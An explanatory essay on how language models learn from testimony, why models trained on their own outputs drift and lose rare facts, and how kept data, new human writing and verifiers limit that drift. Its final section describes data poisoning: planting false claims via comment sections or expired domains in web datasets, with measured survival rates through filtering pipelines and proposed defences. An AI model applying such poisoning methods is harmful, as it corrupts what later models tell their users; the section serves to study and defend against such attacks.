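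Philosophers still disagree about how much a listener must check before believing a speaker. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that we are entitled to accept what others tell us unless we have a reason not to. Elizabeth Fricker replied that this would license gullibility, and that a listener must keep watching for signs that a speaker is dishonest or ill-informed. The source preference experiments suggest that models respond to such signs unevenly, so their reliance on testimony is easier to defend on Burge's view than on Fricker's.

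Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), described a teacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils come to know things that she doesn't believe. If Lackey is right, a chatbot could also pass on knowledge without having any beliefs, as long as its statements were reliable. How often chatbots are right would then matter more than whether they care about truth, which Hicks and colleagues say they don't.

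Perception is one of the remaining differences between people and models. A child who hears that it is raining can look out of the window, and thousands of small checks like this help the child learn which kinds of report to trust. A text-only model has no such history. Models that can run code or use a camera have something closer to it, but only for matters that code or a camera can check.

Accountability is another check on truth. Richard Moran argued in 2005 that telling someone something is partly a promise, because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. An archivist who gives the wrong date can be embarrassed, and may lose readers' trust or even a job. We can complain to the company behind a chatbot, but the chatbot has no reputation to protect in that sense, and it can rarely hold the blog's author responsible.

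People also learn over time how reliable their sources are. A resident who catches the blog in one mistake will read its next post more carefully. A chatbot that retrieves the blog usually has no record of whether the blog's earlier claims were right. Developers could supply that record, as Preseen is trying to do for pundits. This would be harder for local history blogs, because hardly anyone checks their claims.

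## How models trained on their own outputs drift from reality

If nobody checks what a model writes before the next model learns from it, mistakes can build up from one generation to the next. Researchers usually study this in an extreme form called replacement:

1. Train a model on real data.
2. Use the model to generate a new dataset of the same size.
3. Discard the old data.
4. Train the next model on the new dataset, then go back to step 2.

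Developers don't replace all their training data with model outputs, because old web pages are still available after a model has learned from them. Keeping the old data, or adding new human writing each time, changes the outcome a great deal. Most of the alarming results come from experiments that do replace all the data, which show the effect of copying by itself.

### Where the errors come from

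*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024), the best-known study of this loop, attributes the drift to three kinds of error. The first and main one comes from finite samples, since a dataset never has exactly the same proportions as the distribution it came from. The second comes from limits on what a model can represent. For example, a single bell curve can't reproduce data with two separate peaks, however much data there is. The third comes from imperfect training, which may leave a model worse than it could have been. The next generation learns these errors as if they were data.

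Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, shows how much the type of model matters. He trained successive generations of small models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and counted how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) were still in the training text. One model, which used counts of three-word sequences and so could not misspell anything, kept 20% of the rare words after twelve generations. Another, which wrote letter by letter, misspelled most rare words in its first generation and kept only 4% after six, though it also had less text to learn from.

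### Why rare cases vanish first

Finite samples are enough to cause losses even if every model is perfect. Suppose again that nine pages date the bridge to 1911 and one gives the correct year, 1921. A model copies these proportions exactly and writes ten new pages. The chance that none of them says 1921 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and if that happens no later model in the loop can recover the date. In general, a statement that makes up a share q of the text is missing from M new samples with probability

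(1 − q)^M

With a thousand samples, a statement that makes up 1% of the text is almost certain to survive the first copy, while one that makes up 0.1% has a 37% chance of vanishing. A larger corpus makes the 1% statement even more likely to survive, but it doesn't help a statement that appears only once, such as a birthday given in a single obituary. With M samples, the chance that such a statement vanishes is (1 − 1/M)^M, which stays close to 37% however large M is.

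If the loop runs for long enough, it drifts away from the original data until only one version is left. Shumailov and colleagues point out that each version's chance of being the one left equals its share of the original data, so the bridge would end up with the date 1911 in 90% of runs and 1921 in 10%. Whether a date is true doesn't affect its chance of surviving, so a common mistake is more likely to survive than a rare truth.

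The last stage could take a very long time. In this simple setting, the expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy, or variety, of the original data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculate that with web-sized datasets, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, also conclude that models forget slowly when distributions are simple and samples are large. Rare facts can still be lost early, because a statement that appears only once in the data can disappear in the first copy.

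Le tested whether sampling alone could explain the loss of rare words. He used a calculation from population genetics, where rare gene variants die out by chance in the same way, with only the word frequencies as input. Its predictions for the three-word models were within three percentage points of the real results at every generation, even though he had not fitted it to those results.

### The bell curve, step by step

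A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, has an average and a spread, and replacement affects them differently. Suppose the original data are the heights of adults, with mean μ₀ = 170 cm and standard deviation σ₀ = 10 cm. Each generation draws n heights x₁, …, xₙ from the previous generation's curve and fits a new curve to them:

μ_{t+1} = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

σ²_{t+1} = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − μ_{t+1})²

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the mean and variance of the curve the heights came from. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate unbiased.

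The mean takes a random walk. The average of n heights misses the curve's mean by some amount, and the expected square of that miss is σ_t²/n. The next generation then misses the new mean, with no tendency to move back towards 170. Because the misses are equally likely to go up or down, their expected squares simply add. The expected variance also stays at σ₀², so every generation adds the same amount:

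E[(μ_t − μ₀)²] = t · σ₀²/n

With n = 100 and t = 100, this equals σ₀², so the root-mean-square drift is one original standard deviation, or 10 cm.

The variance behaves less intuitively. Each generation multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but repeated multiplication tends to shrink a number. A rise of 10% and then a fall of 10% leave 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. Here the logarithm of the factor averages about −1/(n − 1), so the variance in a typical run is roughly

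σ_t² ≈ σ₀² · e^(−t/(n−1))

After 100 generations with n = 100, about 36% of the original variance remains, and the standard deviation has fallen from 10 cm to 6 cm.

| Generations, with n = 100 | Root-mean-square drift of the mean | Typical (median) variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 σ₀ | 91% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.71 σ₀ | 60% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.00 σ₀ | 36% | 100% |
| 500 | 2.24 σ₀ | 0.6% | 100% |

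The average in the last column stays at 100% because the variance grows very large in a few runs, which offsets the many runs where it shrinks.

As the curve narrows, extreme values become rarer faster than moderate ones. If the mean height stayed at 170 cm and the standard deviation fell from 10 cm to 6 cm, the share of people taller than 175 cm would drop from 31% to 20%, while the share taller than 190 cm would drop from about one in 44 to about one in 2,300.

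Theorems about this loop can make the drift sound worse than it is in a typical run. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit while the variance tends to zero. But the mean moves in steps proportional to the current spread, so it stops moving as the spread vanishes, as Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) explain in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. The expected distance keeps growing because of rare runs with an enormous variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found the same difference between the average and the typical run when only the variance has to be estimated. The estimate's expected squared error tends to infinity, although the estimated variance almost certainly becomes tiny.

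Larger samples slow the process. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the variance is known to be 1 and the sample size doubles every generation, the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds 2/n, where n is the original sample size.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the drifting mean or the shrinking spread does more harm. Shumailov and colleagues used a measure that, for a single quantity such as height, equals the expected value of (μ_t − μ₀)² + (σ_t − σ₀)². Schaeffer and colleagues noted that this measure grows without limit only because of the first term, which tracks the mean. They write that the second term tends to zero. Its expected value actually levels off at 2σ₀², but their conclusion holds. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* measures lost information instead and finds that the two effects contribute equally. A model that has to estimate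 the variance, as all practical models do, loses information twice as fast as one that is given the variance.

### Language models and images

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, for their language experiment. They trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then wrote 64 tokens to follow each block, and these continuations became the training text for the next generation. Every generation started from a pretrained model.

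They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity on real Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| No wikitext2 training | 115 |
| Real articles | 34 on average |
| Generated text, no original data kept | Rose from 20 to 28 |
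| Generated text, with 10% of the original data | "Minor degradation" |

The run without original data starts below 34, probably because the researchers continued from their best-performing model. Their *Author Correction* (2025) changed one symbol in the theory but did not change these results.

A perplexity of 28 is much worse than 20 but far better than 115, so the models still learned a good deal from text written by other models. Their output changed more noticeably than their perplexity. Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some sequences that it would almost never have generated. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, generation 5 listed languages and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity. Accuracy was already poor in generation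 0, which had learned from real articles but described a late 19th-century church as an 18th-century one.

The prompts in this experiment always came from real articles, so some human writing entered every generation, which should have slowed the drift. But the models chose their continuations by beam search, which favours probable sequences and therefore common wording, and this should have sped it up. Le repeated the experiment with random sampling and no human prompts. Perplexity on real text rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, and the training text kept 59% of its rare words, more than the 33% his genetic calculation predicted. Le suggests that the pretrained parameters, which every generation started from, kept supplying words that the generated text had lost. If so, neither experiment fully replaced human data with model output, because every generation still drew on what the model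 had learned from human writing before the loop began.

Selecting the most typical outputs made the loss of rare words much worse. When Le kept the half of the samples that the model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words remained at the end, compared with 57% when he kept a random half.

Alemohammad and colleagues trained their image models from scratch in each generation, so nothing from earlier training could make up for the losses. A model that generated faces produced a faint cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. A model that generated handwritten digits produced illegible ones by generation 10. The researchers then biased sampling towards high-quality images, as people do when they post only their best results. The digits stayed legible, but by generation 10 the model produced almost the same version of each digit every time. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan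 (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, show mathematically that small errors in such image models fade over later generations at a rate that depends on how much fresh data each generation receives.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Whether these experiments show model collapse depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. The table applies each one to the OPT-125m run in which Shumailov and colleagues kept no original data.

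| What counts as collapse | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| 1. Error on real data rises catastrophically | Depends on what is catastrophic |
| 2. Error on real data rises at all | Yes |
| 3. Error on real data grows without limit | No |
| 4. Variety shrinks towards zero | Not by the end of the run |
| 5. The usual relationship between data and performance changes | Not tested |
| 6. Distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together | No |
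| 7. Rare content disappears | No |
| 8. The model produces content unlike any real data | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues gave the verdicts on definitions 3, 6, 7 and 8, and the other verdicts follow from the published results. They point out that the error rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, a real but limited loss. Their verdict on rare content is open to dispute because Shumailov and colleagues did not count rare words directly. When Le counted them using the same model, 41% had disappeared after ten generations.

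Researchers have also disagreed about whether a single graph shows collapse. In one experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real images in the training data, and the face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, are building a shared testing framework, partly because studies measure collapse in such different ways.

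None of the eight definitions depends on whether a model's statements are true. The last one comes closest, but a false statement such as "the bridge opened in 1911" can look exactly like real data.

### Fluent text that stops being true

A model can lose variety without becoming less accurate. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) used logical expressions, whose correctness a program can verify, and reported that correctness rose over the generations while the outputs became more alike.

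A small slip can lead to a larger error, partly because a model ordinarily can't go back and change a token it has already written. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that the model has to continue from the wrong word, and that a capable model will then produce a coherent but false story. The next model in the loop learns from that whole story. In the paper's example, a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling losses soon changed in meaning as models rewrote it over six rounds of training.

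Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic. To track its factual accuracy, they tested it after each round on questions from five subjects in the MMLU benchmark, including geography, world religions and US history. They describe three stages. At first the model answers correctly. Then it gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence. In the last stage, its accuracy is close to guessing and its text becomes incoherent.

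One question, based on a passage about Hernán Cortés, was why the Spanish came to the Americas. With 25% synthetic text, the model first gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By generation 6 it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and claimed that the passage said so explicitly. With 50% synthetic text, it was giving this wrong answer by generation 4. With 100%, by generation 4 it was writing fragments about "a brutal and brutal spectacle" instead of answering the question.

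The training text may not have erased the facts. In the US history test, accuracy averaged 72% across the generations when the prompt asked for a short answer, but 41% when it began with worked examples. A model that had lost the facts would presumably do badly with both prompts, so some of the drop in accuracy probably came from losing the ability to follow the format. Also, none of the runs used only human-written text, and repeated training on plain Wikipedia text might weaken a small model's ability to answer questions even if people had written all of it.

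Some details are also inconsistent. All the runs should start from the same unmodified model, but in the published example the 100% run gives the wrong answer before any training. The study is still useful evidence that a model can stay fluent and confident while its answers get worse, but it doesn't show how much of the decline comes from synthetic text.

Le's study includes the comparison that the Gemma experiment lacked. He invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and generated simple sentences like "X lives in Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in each generation's text, and about half appeared roughly once. He then trained each generation of OPT-125m on a mixture of new, accurate sentences and sentences from the previous model. In later generations, the model named the right city for 19% of the people when 30% of the text was new, compared with 55% for a model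 trained only on new, accurate text. Both models trained repeatedly on the same amount of text, so this is much stronger evidence than the Gemma experiment that the model-generated sentences caused the gap.

Even accurate copying causes errors when the facts change. If the town closes its bridge to cars, a model that repeats older sentences describing the bridge as open will be wrong, although those sentences were true when written. Le simulated this by moving some of his invented people to new cities between generations. When 40% moved each time, the model trained on the mixture gave a former city for 8% of people, compared with at most 3% for one trained only on new text.

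These models all restarted from the same pretrained parameters. Le also tried continuing from the previous generation's parameters, so each model kept what earlier ones had learned. When nobody moved, accuracy rose to 65%, higher than with entirely new text, because the model could add to its knowledge in every round. But when 40% moved, accuracy fell to 28%, and the model gave an outdated city for 21% of the people.

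## When real, accumulated or checked data stop the drift

Replacing old data with model output discards text that could correct a model's mistakes. A developer can instead keep the old data, add new human writing for each round of training, or check what models write before training on it. The first two keep a model's output close to what people have written, and checking can also remove errors that people made.

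### Keeping the old data

Under accumulation, developers add each generation's output to the training data and discard nothing. To see why this helps, suppose a model estimates average height from real measurements, with an error of e₁. It then generates a new dataset of the same size, whose average differs from the model's estimate by a random amount, e₂. Under replacement, the second model uses only the new dataset, so its error is e₁ + e₂. Under accumulation, it uses both datasets, whose averages are off by e₁ and e₁ + e₂, so its error is e₁ + e₂/2. The third dataset makes up a third of the combined data, so it adds only e₃/3 to the error.

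If each dataset's own error has an expected square of v, the expected squared error after t generations is:

Replacement: v · t

Accumulation: v · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved that the same bound holds for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. In this case, v equals σ²d/(T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise and T is the number of examples that each generation adds.

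| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 v | 1.00 v | 1.00 v |
| 10 | 10 v | 2.93 v | 1.55 v |
| 100 | 100 v | 5.19 v | 1.63 v |
| 1,000 | 1,000 v | 7.49 v | 1.64 v |

In the middle column, each model learns only from the previous model's output but gets as much data as it would under accumulation. The error still grows without limit from model to model, though very slowly, so part of accumulation's advantage comes from having more data.

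A bounded error can still be large, because the first error, e₁, never shrinks. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that if no new real data arrive, a learner would do better to ignore everything after the first dataset. Its expected squared error would then stay at v instead of rising towards 1.645v. In this setting, synthetic data only increase the error, and accumulation limits the increase.

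In the bridge example, suppose that nine pages give the date as 1911 and one gives the correct date, 1921. Models then add pages one at a time, each copying the date from a page picked at random from all those so far. Because the pages accumulate, the correct date can't disappear, though it could under replacement. Its share of the pages drifts before settling, a process mathematicians call a Pólya urn. The final share averages 10%, the same as at the start, with about a 9% chance of ending below 1%. "Real" data in this research means data from the original source, which may itself be wrong.

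Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The table shows the models' loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 4, replacement with growing datasets |
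|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, with a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not tested |

The loss fell slightly when data accumulated, probably because later models trained for longer. With a fifth of the stories, three passes over the real stories gave a first-generation loss of 1.99, lower than the 2.28 from a single pass over the real stories and three synthetic datasets.

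Accumulation worked less well for images of faces, where the error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it could still represent them but had mostly stopped generating them.

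Developers may not be able to afford to train on an ever-growing pile of data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three training workflows on Gaussian estimation, a more flexible method of estimating distributions, and the further training of language models:

- Replacing all the data each time led to collapse in every setting.
- Accumulating all the data kept the error from diverging, even though the share of real data tended to zero.
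- Accumulating the data but training each generation on a fixed-size subset made performance decline slowly.

The fixed-size version probably best matches the situation of a developer with a limited computing budget, although developers choose their subsets by quality, not at random. Stability is also a modest standard. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that, in work by Kazdan and colleagues, accumulating so much synthetic data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

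### How much new human writing is needed

New human writing can reduce the error that accumulation leaves in place, but researchers seem to disagree about how much of it a model needs. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached one of the most pessimistic results. They studied linear regression on a mixture of real data and synthetic data whose underlying rule differs from the real one. When the data greatly outnumber the inputs, the error is approximately

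σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, d is the number of inputs, σ² is the noise variance, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the synthetic rule is from the real one. The fitted rule ends up a fraction p of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one, so the squared error contains p². More data shrink the first term but not the second, so performance eventually stops improving. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and warn that a synthetic share of 1% can cause it.

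However, a 1% synthetic share does little harm until the dataset is very large. If σ² = 1, c² = 1 and d = 100, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.01, a hundred times larger, and the two become equal only at a million examples. With a 10% synthetic share, they are equal at 10,000 examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories, some of which another GPT-2 model had written. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. They expected improvement to plateau, but the experiment didn't establish that. Their theory also predicts that larger models can suffer more when the synthetic data are poor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) examines the role of model size further and describes conditions under which synthetic data help by reducing a model's systematic error.

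Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion for Gaussian data. In their loop, each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model. The next model trains on everything collected so far and has no way to tell the two kinds apart. They proved that its error tends to zero if and only if this sum is infinite:

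Σ (1 − α_t) · n_t / N_{t+1}

Here α_t is the synthetic share of batch t, n_t is the size of that batch, and N_{t+1} is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is therefore the share of the pool that is newly added real data.

With batches of equal size, n_t/N_{t+1} shrinks roughly like 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, any fixed share of real data is enough, however small. The share can even tend to zero if it does so slowly enough. For example, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) works and is still about 14% at the thousandth batch, while a share of 1/√t, about 3% at that point, falls too fast.

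The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues' main formula is for synthetic data with a fixed flaw, which no amount of training corrects. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the model that generates the synthetic data also learns from real samples, which bring it closer to the truth, so its next samples are better. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same effect when they let the generator learn too. If half of each dataset is synthetic, the existing flaw shrinks by a factor of four each round. In their simulations, though, this did worse than training on the real half alone.

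The web probably contains both kinds of text. Pages that a chatbot wrote in 2023 keep their mistakes, while newer models may write better pages. Some flaws, such as a preference for common wording, could also persist across generations of models. Turgeman and Tirer's theory leaves out flaws of this kind, because a Gaussian model can represent Gaussian data perfectly. When they trained image generators in a similar loop, every mixture that included new real images improved on the first model, but the improvement eventually stopped when the synthetic share was large.

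Even in the Gaussian case, avoiding collapse in the long run may be of little practical use if learning becomes too slow. Turgeman and Tirer found that the speed changes once more than half of the new data is synthetic:

| Synthetic share of new data | Data needed to halve the squared error of the mean |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
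| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times as much |

Amin and colleagues found that half is also a critical point for classification, where standard training can get permanently stuck. Suppose no page in the first corpus gives the bridge's date, and the model guesses 1911. Later, some people publish the correct date, 1921, while others publish the model's answer, and each new model gives whichever date is more common. If a share α of the new pages comes from models, and α is above a half, the chance that 1921 never catches up with 1911 is 2α − 1. When α is 75%, that chance is 50%. If 1921 does take the lead, the models start repeating it too.

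They also designed training methods that avoid this trap however much synthetic data there is, as long as some new data is real. One method gives more weight to pages that disagree with the previous model. If the previous model's answer is 1911, a page that gives 1921 cannot have come from it and must be real. The proof assumes that real labels are always correct and that the learner has identified the exact model that produced the synthetic ones. On the web, a page that disagrees could come from another chatbot, a careless blogger or someone spreading a lie.

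Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that earlier work underestimated how much human data a model needs because it used an unsuitable measure of distance. If two distributions over n outcomes are each spread evenly over a different half, they share no outcomes, yet the straight-line distance between them is 2/√n, or only 0.02 for 10,000 outcomes. A small straight-line distance therefore doesn't guarantee that two distributions are similar. Marchi and colleagues instead used the Fisher–Rao distance, which is π/2 for such a pair regardless of n.

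With this measure, they need the ratio of human to synthetic data to grow faster than n^2.5 to guarantee an error that shrinks like 1/n. Doubling the number of outcomes would then require more than five times the ratio. This is a sufficient condition, so it doesn't prove that a model with less human data would collapse. Their model also allows another flaw that learning doesn't remove, in which the generator distorts its output every time by sampling at a chosen "temperature", which can favour common outcomes.

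All of these guarantees concern the distribution of the real data, so even a model that matched it perfectly would repeat people's mistakes as often as people make them.

### Checking synthetic data before training on it

A verifier can improve on this because it accepts or rejects each output before the next model learns from it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues tested this approach in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), reasoning that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. They trained models to calculate eigenvalues, a property of matrices, and to summarise news articles. In both tasks, training on unselected outputs made performance worse, but selecting outputs with a verifier could prevent this, even when the verifier made mistakes.

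How well selection works depends on two rates. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right one, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The share of right answers among those kept is

(1 − p)φ / [(1 − p)φ + pψ]

Suppose 30% of the outputs are wrong, and the verifier keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers then rises from 70% to 87.5%. Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is right by φ/ψ, the ratio of those two keep rates, which is 3 here. In a simple classification problem with plenty of data and scattered errors, it can be enough for most of the selected labels to be right. With a ratio of 3, most would be right even if 70% of the original labels were wrong.

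A rough calculation shows what this means over many generations. Assume that under replacement each model copies the statements it learned from, turns 2% of the true ones into false ones and never corrects a false one. A verifier then filters the output. In the long run, the share of false statements that remain after filtering depends on the ratio φ/ψ:

| φ/ψ | False statements in the long run |
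|---|---|
| 1 (cannot tell true from false) | 100% |
| 1.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

The errors level off only if φ/ψ is greater than 1/(1 − 0.02), or about 1.02. A verifier barely better than chance can therefore stop the drift, but only a good one can keep the text accurate.

An average ratio can mislead, because a verifier may be excellent on some statements and useless on others. The ratio can be enormous for a proof in Lean or a program with thorough tests. For the bridge, a second language model trained on the same ten pages would probably accept 1911 as readily as the first. It might even reject 1921 as the less likely date. The ratio would then be below 1, and the truth would disappear faster with selection than without it. Adding more verifiers with the same blind spot wouldn't help, although their agreement might look reassuring.

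The filter also has to test for truth rather than plausibility. A filter that kept only what a model rates most likely, as in Le's experiment, could discard correct but unusual facts along with the mistakes. Marchi and colleagues caution that curating synthetic data takes a good deal of computing and "relies heavily on the quality and robustness of the verifier itself".

Training on model outputs can make later models more accurate if something can check those outputs without relying on what the generator learned. For subjects with no such check, including most local history, the only protection against drift is old records and new human writing, and their accuracy depends on the people who wrote them.

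### How much of the web is machine-written

Given the results of Turgeman and Tirer and of Amin and colleagues, it matters whether models write more than half of new text. Visokay and colleagues put the share at only about 24% of crawlable pages, but their estimate includes old pages, while the theories concern the share of each new batch.

In 2025 the marketing company Graphite got a higher figure for new articles when it ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. It estimated that machine-written articles had overtaken human-written ones among new publications in November 2024, and that the two had stayed roughly level since. But articles are only one type of page, and this estimate also describes the web before filtering.

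Both estimates depend on how often the detector makes mistakes. If it flags a share s of machine-written pages and a share f of human ones, and flags a share m of all pages, the true machine-written share is

(m − f)/(s − f)

Graphite reported that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of articles it had generated with GPT-4o. At those error rates, if the detector flags 50% of articles, about 48% are AI-generated. Articles written by other models or edited by a person may be harder to catch. If the detector caught only 70% of all AI-generated articles, flagging 50% would imply a true share of about 70%.

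Developers could use detectors to remove machine-written text, and Turgeman and Tirer calculated how much perfect detection would help. The benefit stays limited, however much data accumulates, when less than half of the new data is synthetic, but at 90% to 95%, removing the synthetic samples from a pool of a million makes it about a thousand times more informative.

Real detectors are far from perfect. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) built one that scores a whole corpus instead of single pages. It measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. It calculates how far these measurements are from those of human text written before chatbots were widely used. The score ranked corpora by how much synthetic text they contained, even when that text came from a model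 family new to the detector.

Setting the cutoff was harder. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so a detector can mistake them for machine output. With a simple cutoff, the tool flagged about four times as many clean samples as intended, and Myakala and colleagues needed a more careful calibration to fix this. They also found no loss of accuracy when they trained a model on the contaminated data, so they could not show that removing the synthetic text helps, and removing more text than was synthetic risked doing harm. These were small experiments by independent researchers, and the synthetic text came from a single generation of models.

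A detector also differs from a verifier because it checks whether a machine wrote the text, not whether the text is correct. It would flag an accurate machine-written page about the bridge and pass the blogger's mistake.

### Synthetic data in current models

Some developers openly report training on a lot of synthetic data, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. Microsoft said in its Phi-4 technical report (2024) that synthetic data made up 40% of the pretraining mix and rewritten web pages another 15%. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a model to rewrite factual text in different styles, according to its report on Kimi K2 (2025). In its test, training once on ten rewrites gave about 29% accuracy on SimpleQA, compared with about 24% for training ten times on the original.

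Moonshot also compared the rewrites with their sources to check that they kept the meaning. This guards against new errors, but a faithful rewrite of the local history blog would still contain the incorrect 1911 date. These practices are very different from the replacement loop because the developers choose the source material, keep human text in the training data and usually filter the results.

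The type of synthetic data matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing rephrased web text with natural text did not degrade performance at the scales tested, and that most of the benefits of synthetic data came from rephrasing. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse, especially with small amounts of data, in patterns that resembled model collapse. One possible reason is that a rewrite stays tied to a particular human document, while a new passage depends more on the information stored in the model. The study covered a single round of training, so it can't show what would happen if later models were trained on these models' outputs.

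None of the experiments described here shows that a deployed assistant has collapsed. Researchers trained the models that collapsed specifically for these experiments, usually at a small scale and often without any new human data. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have continued to improve dramatically while training on web data that may include earlier models' output. This is good evidence against a general breakdown, but not against a gradual loss of obscure facts, which most benchmarks would miss. To check for this, researchers could ask successive models about rare facts recorded before 2022 and compare their accuracy on each fact with how often it appears in the training data. For most commercial models, only the developers have that training data.

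## Planted text in training data

A model can lose or garble obscure facts by accident, but people can also publish text to change what a later model will say, which researchers call data poisoning. Suppose the hotel owner knows the bridge opened in 1921 but wants to advertise it as the oldest in the county, and so posts comments under articles about the area saying it opened in 1911. The plan works only if the comments get into a training corpus and a model trained on that corpus repeats the date. Most researchers have tested one of these conditions and assumed the other.

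### Getting into a corpus

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that public datasets can change after their makers have finished them. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because copyright, privacy or storage costs prevent the makers from distributing the images. Each user of such a list has to download the images, sometimes years later, and by then an address may have a new owner who puts something else there. The team calculated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% of the images in any one of ten datasets, and at least 0.79% in the most vulnerable one. They knew of no case of anyone poisoning a dataset of this size.

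Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages, so a later change of owner doesn't affect them. But the copies also preserve any mistakes that were on the pages when they were saved. Even if a volunteer quickly corrects a false date on a site that anyone can edit, a copy saved before the correction will still contain the error.

Carlini and colleagues proposed a remedy for each problem. The maker of a list can publish a cryptographic hash of every item, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Anyone who downloads the item can then reject an altered version. The makers of six of the ten datasets adopted this check, although it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing an image. The makers of snapshots can save pages in an unpredictable order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have time to undo the bad ones. A hash shows only that a file is unchanged,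 so a blog post that gave 1911 from the start would pass.

Graf and colleagues studied planting text through comment sections, which doesn't require control over a website. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted ones averaging about 38 words, then ran the copies through extraction and filtering software used for Olmo 3. They posted nothing on real websites.

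| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 of the pages, or 5.5%. For a page picked at random from the crawl, the chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The paper's main analysis also gives 0.13%, but its introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match the measured rates.

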